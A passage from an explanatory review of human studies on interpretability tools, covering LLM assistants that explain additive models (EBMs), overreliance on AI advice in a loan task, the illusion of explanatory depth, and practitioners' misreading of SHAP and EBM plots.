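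The researchers recruited 42 people online whose jobs involved making decisions. They paid each person £7.46, plus up to £8 for accurate predictions. Everyone saw the EBM's predictions and graphs. One group could also question an assistant that ran on an OpenAI language model and had access to the EBM. The other group could read fixed written answers to common questions about the graphs.

Participants first practised on 16 cases, eight that the EBM predicted well and eight that it predicted badly. They learned the true number of rentals after each guess. They then made predictions for new but similar cases, without feedback or either form of help. Finally, they answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the EBM worked and eight about where it was most wrong. For the questions about errors, the correct answer was the range of an input where the weakened EBM differed most from one trained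 on all the data.

Participants predicted better than the EBM, with an average error of 99.3 rentals compared with 120.6. They also scored above chance on both sets of questions, where guessing would give 20% and 17%. But the two groups did about equally well:

| | Assistant | Written guidance | Difference, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 100.7 | 97.9 | +2.9 (−10 to +15) |
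| Questions about how the EBM worked | 50% | 47% | +3 points (−9 to +15) |
| Questions about where it was wrong | 34% | 31% | +3 points (−7 to +13) |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the t-statistics that Kruschel and colleagues report. They make a very large benefit unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. Any reduction in prediction error compared with the written guidance was probably no more than about 10 rentals, which is half of the participants' advantage over the EBM. On the eight questions about errors, where people averaged fewer than three correct answers, the assistant could have helped them get one more right, which would be a useful gain, or lowered their score by half a question.

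An experiment with about 21 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is roughly 18 rentals for prediction error. The researchers write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the observed effect was so small. But their estimate of the effect is imprecise, so a larger study could still find a moderate benefit or harm.

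The experiment also had no group that worked without help, so it cannot show whether the assistant or the written guidance helped at all. Participants may have beaten the EBM because they had seen the true numbers during practice, or because they already knew that few people cycle in high winds. The researchers also warned them that the EBM was imperfect, and chose cases where it was unusually easy to beat. The low scores on the error questions suggest that many people could correct a prediction without knowing which part of which graph was wrong, and an auditor needs to know this to repair the model.

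Participants made only modest use of the assistant, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that people had too little incentive to explore, that the task was too simple to raise many questions, or that people already understood enough from the EBM's graphs. They plan a full study with a group that gets no assistance, a more realistic share of bad predictions, and an analysis of how people use the assistant.

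Two features of the design limit how far the experiment's results apply to audits. The researchers took the assistant away before the scored part, so they measured what people had learned from it, whereas an auditor could use it throughout. The assistant also depended on users to ask good questions. A ranked list of flagged effects would show every reader the strange wind graph, including those who never thought to ask about wind, but the experiment did not test such a list.

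### Giving up a correct judgment

An assistant can also make people worse at noticing errors. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing the recommendation of an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

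The researchers compared five groups of 61 or 62 people. The first saw only the recommendation. The second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the recommendation. The third could get the same explanations through a chat with fixed menus. In the fourth group, the chat also referred to the three inputs the participant had named as reasons for the first decision. The fifth could type any question to an assistant that used GPT-4 to choose and describe the explanations.

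| Group | Final accuracy | Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu chat with the user's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last column measures overreliance, which is accepting advice one should reject. People who saw only the recommendation kept their correct answer more than half the time. Every kind of explanation made them more likely to abandon it, and those with the GPT-4 chat kept it only about one time in nine, significantly less often than those with the dashboard. The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant, partly because people also accepted more of the good advice. The average participant would have done better by accepting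 every recommendation, but that would not work for an auditor, who has to catch the cases in which the model is wrong.

The effects on understanding and trust were less clear. According to the abstract, people had better understanding and higher trust with the conversational interface than with the dashboard, but the differences between the dashboard and the menu chats were small and not significant. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups given explanations on the one objective measure of understanding, which compared the three inputs that people said had influenced their decisions with the inputs that SHAP ranked highest. The measure is rough because someone who rightly disagreed with the AI system would also score badly. But the GPT-4 group agreed with the recommendations 89% of the time, so disagreement is unlikely to explain its low score.

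The GPT-4 group did not report more trust than the dashboard group either. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have revealed the increase in overreliance, which He and colleagues found only by looking at what people did with bad advice.

The finding needs replication. The AI system was wrong on only about three of the ten applicants, so each person had few chances to resist bad advice. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan. The explanations also came mostly from methods that approximate a model. An EBM's graphs are exact, but that may not prevent the same mistake. A doctor who suspects that a graph is wrong could read a fluent account of why risk falls at high creatinine and drop a justified objection.

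### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that their participants overrated how well they understood the AI system. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

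An assistant could strengthen the illusion because it supplies an explanation whenever the user wants one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow explanation from an authority for a deep one. This fits the loan study, where people who felt they understood the system better also tended to rely on it too much. But the researchers did not test for the illusion directly, because they did not ask anyone to explain the system and then rate their understanding again.

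Readers could easily test their understanding of an additive model. Before approving the model, they could sketch the graph for creatinine from memory, or say whether the predicted risk is higher at 4 or at 6 mg/dL, and then check their answer against the real graph. Someone who had read only that "risk rises with creatinine" would immediately see what they had missed.

### How well people read the graphs alone

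An assistant should be compared with real readers of component graphs, who make many mistakes. In the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, the 11 data scientists missed most of the flaws built into an income model, yet rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the false spike at age 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense". Only one of the 11 noticed that three employment categories were the same category under different names.

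The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw plots from an additive model and the rest saw SHAP plots of a set of boosted trees. The score axis shows an input's contribution, but very few people could explain it. For plots of single inputs, across both groups, 1.9% described the axis accurately, another 7.5% described it partly, and 48% did not understand the plots at all. Many people thought the scores were the model's predictions. GPT-4 made a similar error when it turned a contribution of 0.29 into a 57.2% risk of death.

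For about half of the participants, the researchers had also rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. People who saw these nonsensical plots had less confidence in the model, especially if they were using the additive model. But they were no more likely to voice a specific suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated it favourably. People did read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, and with less effort.

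In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later tested whether ready-made plots help at all. They gave 119 machine learning practitioners a similar income dataset and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. A control group had to write or adapt code to investigate the model, and the other groups received plots or an interactive tool.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
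|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59.2% | 19.7 minutes |
| EBM plots | 44.2% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 42.4% | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive dashboard for an EBM | 40.9% | 3.3 minutes |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 41.7% | 4.6 minutes |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The people with EBM plots did little better than that, but they weren't guessing. Of their 120 answers, 53 were correct and 55 were wrong options that the researchers had designed to look plausible, for example by matching the most prominent feature of a plot. Only 12 were implausible options. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, which means accepting an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. The interactive tools did not solve this problem, and people found them more tiring than plain plots.

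The experiment does not prove that the plots made people less accurate, because the control group also used a different model (boosted trees instead of an EBM) and spent five times as long on the questions. It is still a reason to worry about assistants, which can provide a plausible answer even faster than a plot can.

A fair test of an assistant would therefore give real readers the same flawed EBM. Some groups would have only the graphs, and others would also have a chat or a checked list of flagged effects. The researchers would record the flaws each person found, the valid effects each person wrongly rejected, and the time taken. They would also need an EBM without flaws, as in the stroke audits. Readers with an assistant could do better than readers with only the graphs even if the assistant made mistakes, because people with graphs alone miss so much.

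### An assistant that starts the conversation

The assistant in the bike-rental study was of little use to people who did not ask it questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for assistants that take more initiative in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Their paper is about language models that explain themselves, but much of the argument applies to a language model that explains an EBM. They compare a good assistant to a teacher, who works out what a student already knows, notices confusion and offers explanations that the student did not know to ask for. Over a long conversation, the user should come to understand the machine accurately as it builds a picture of what the user knows.

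For example, such an assistant might detect that a doctor mistakes contributions for probabilities and correct this before discussing creatinine. It might then prompt the doctor to predict the shape of the curve and point out where the prediction differs from the graph. Having to commit to an answer first would also counter the illusion of explanatory depth. However, the evidence so far is not encouraging. In the loan study, one menu chat brought up participants' own reasons to make them think harder, but it did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary menu chat. That chat followed fixed rules, so a more adaptive assistant might do better.

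Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation can miss important behaviour, and that methods which inspect a model's internals may be better for high-stakes uses, especially if the language model might be deceptive. Missed behaviour is less of a problem with an additive model, because a program can list large effects that the conversation didn't cover. They also concede that language models often don't know why they behave as they do. An assistant describing an EBM can avoid this problem by looking up the EBM's calculation, but the problem remains when a user asks why the assistant flagged one effect and ignored another.

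They also acknowledge that two people may have very different conversations and no common explanation to discuss. They propose that the assistant write a summary at the end, which users can check and correct. With an EBM, colleagues can also go back to the same graphs.

The hardest problem Kim and colleagues describe is evaluation. The user's replies shape the explanation, so researchers cannot easily repeat a conversation or isolate what made it work. Language models can stand in for users during development, but tests with people remain necessary because the aim is to teach people. They suggest testing whether a person can predict the model's output for a new input. This test is easy to grade with an EBM because its graphs and intercept give its exact prediction for any patient.
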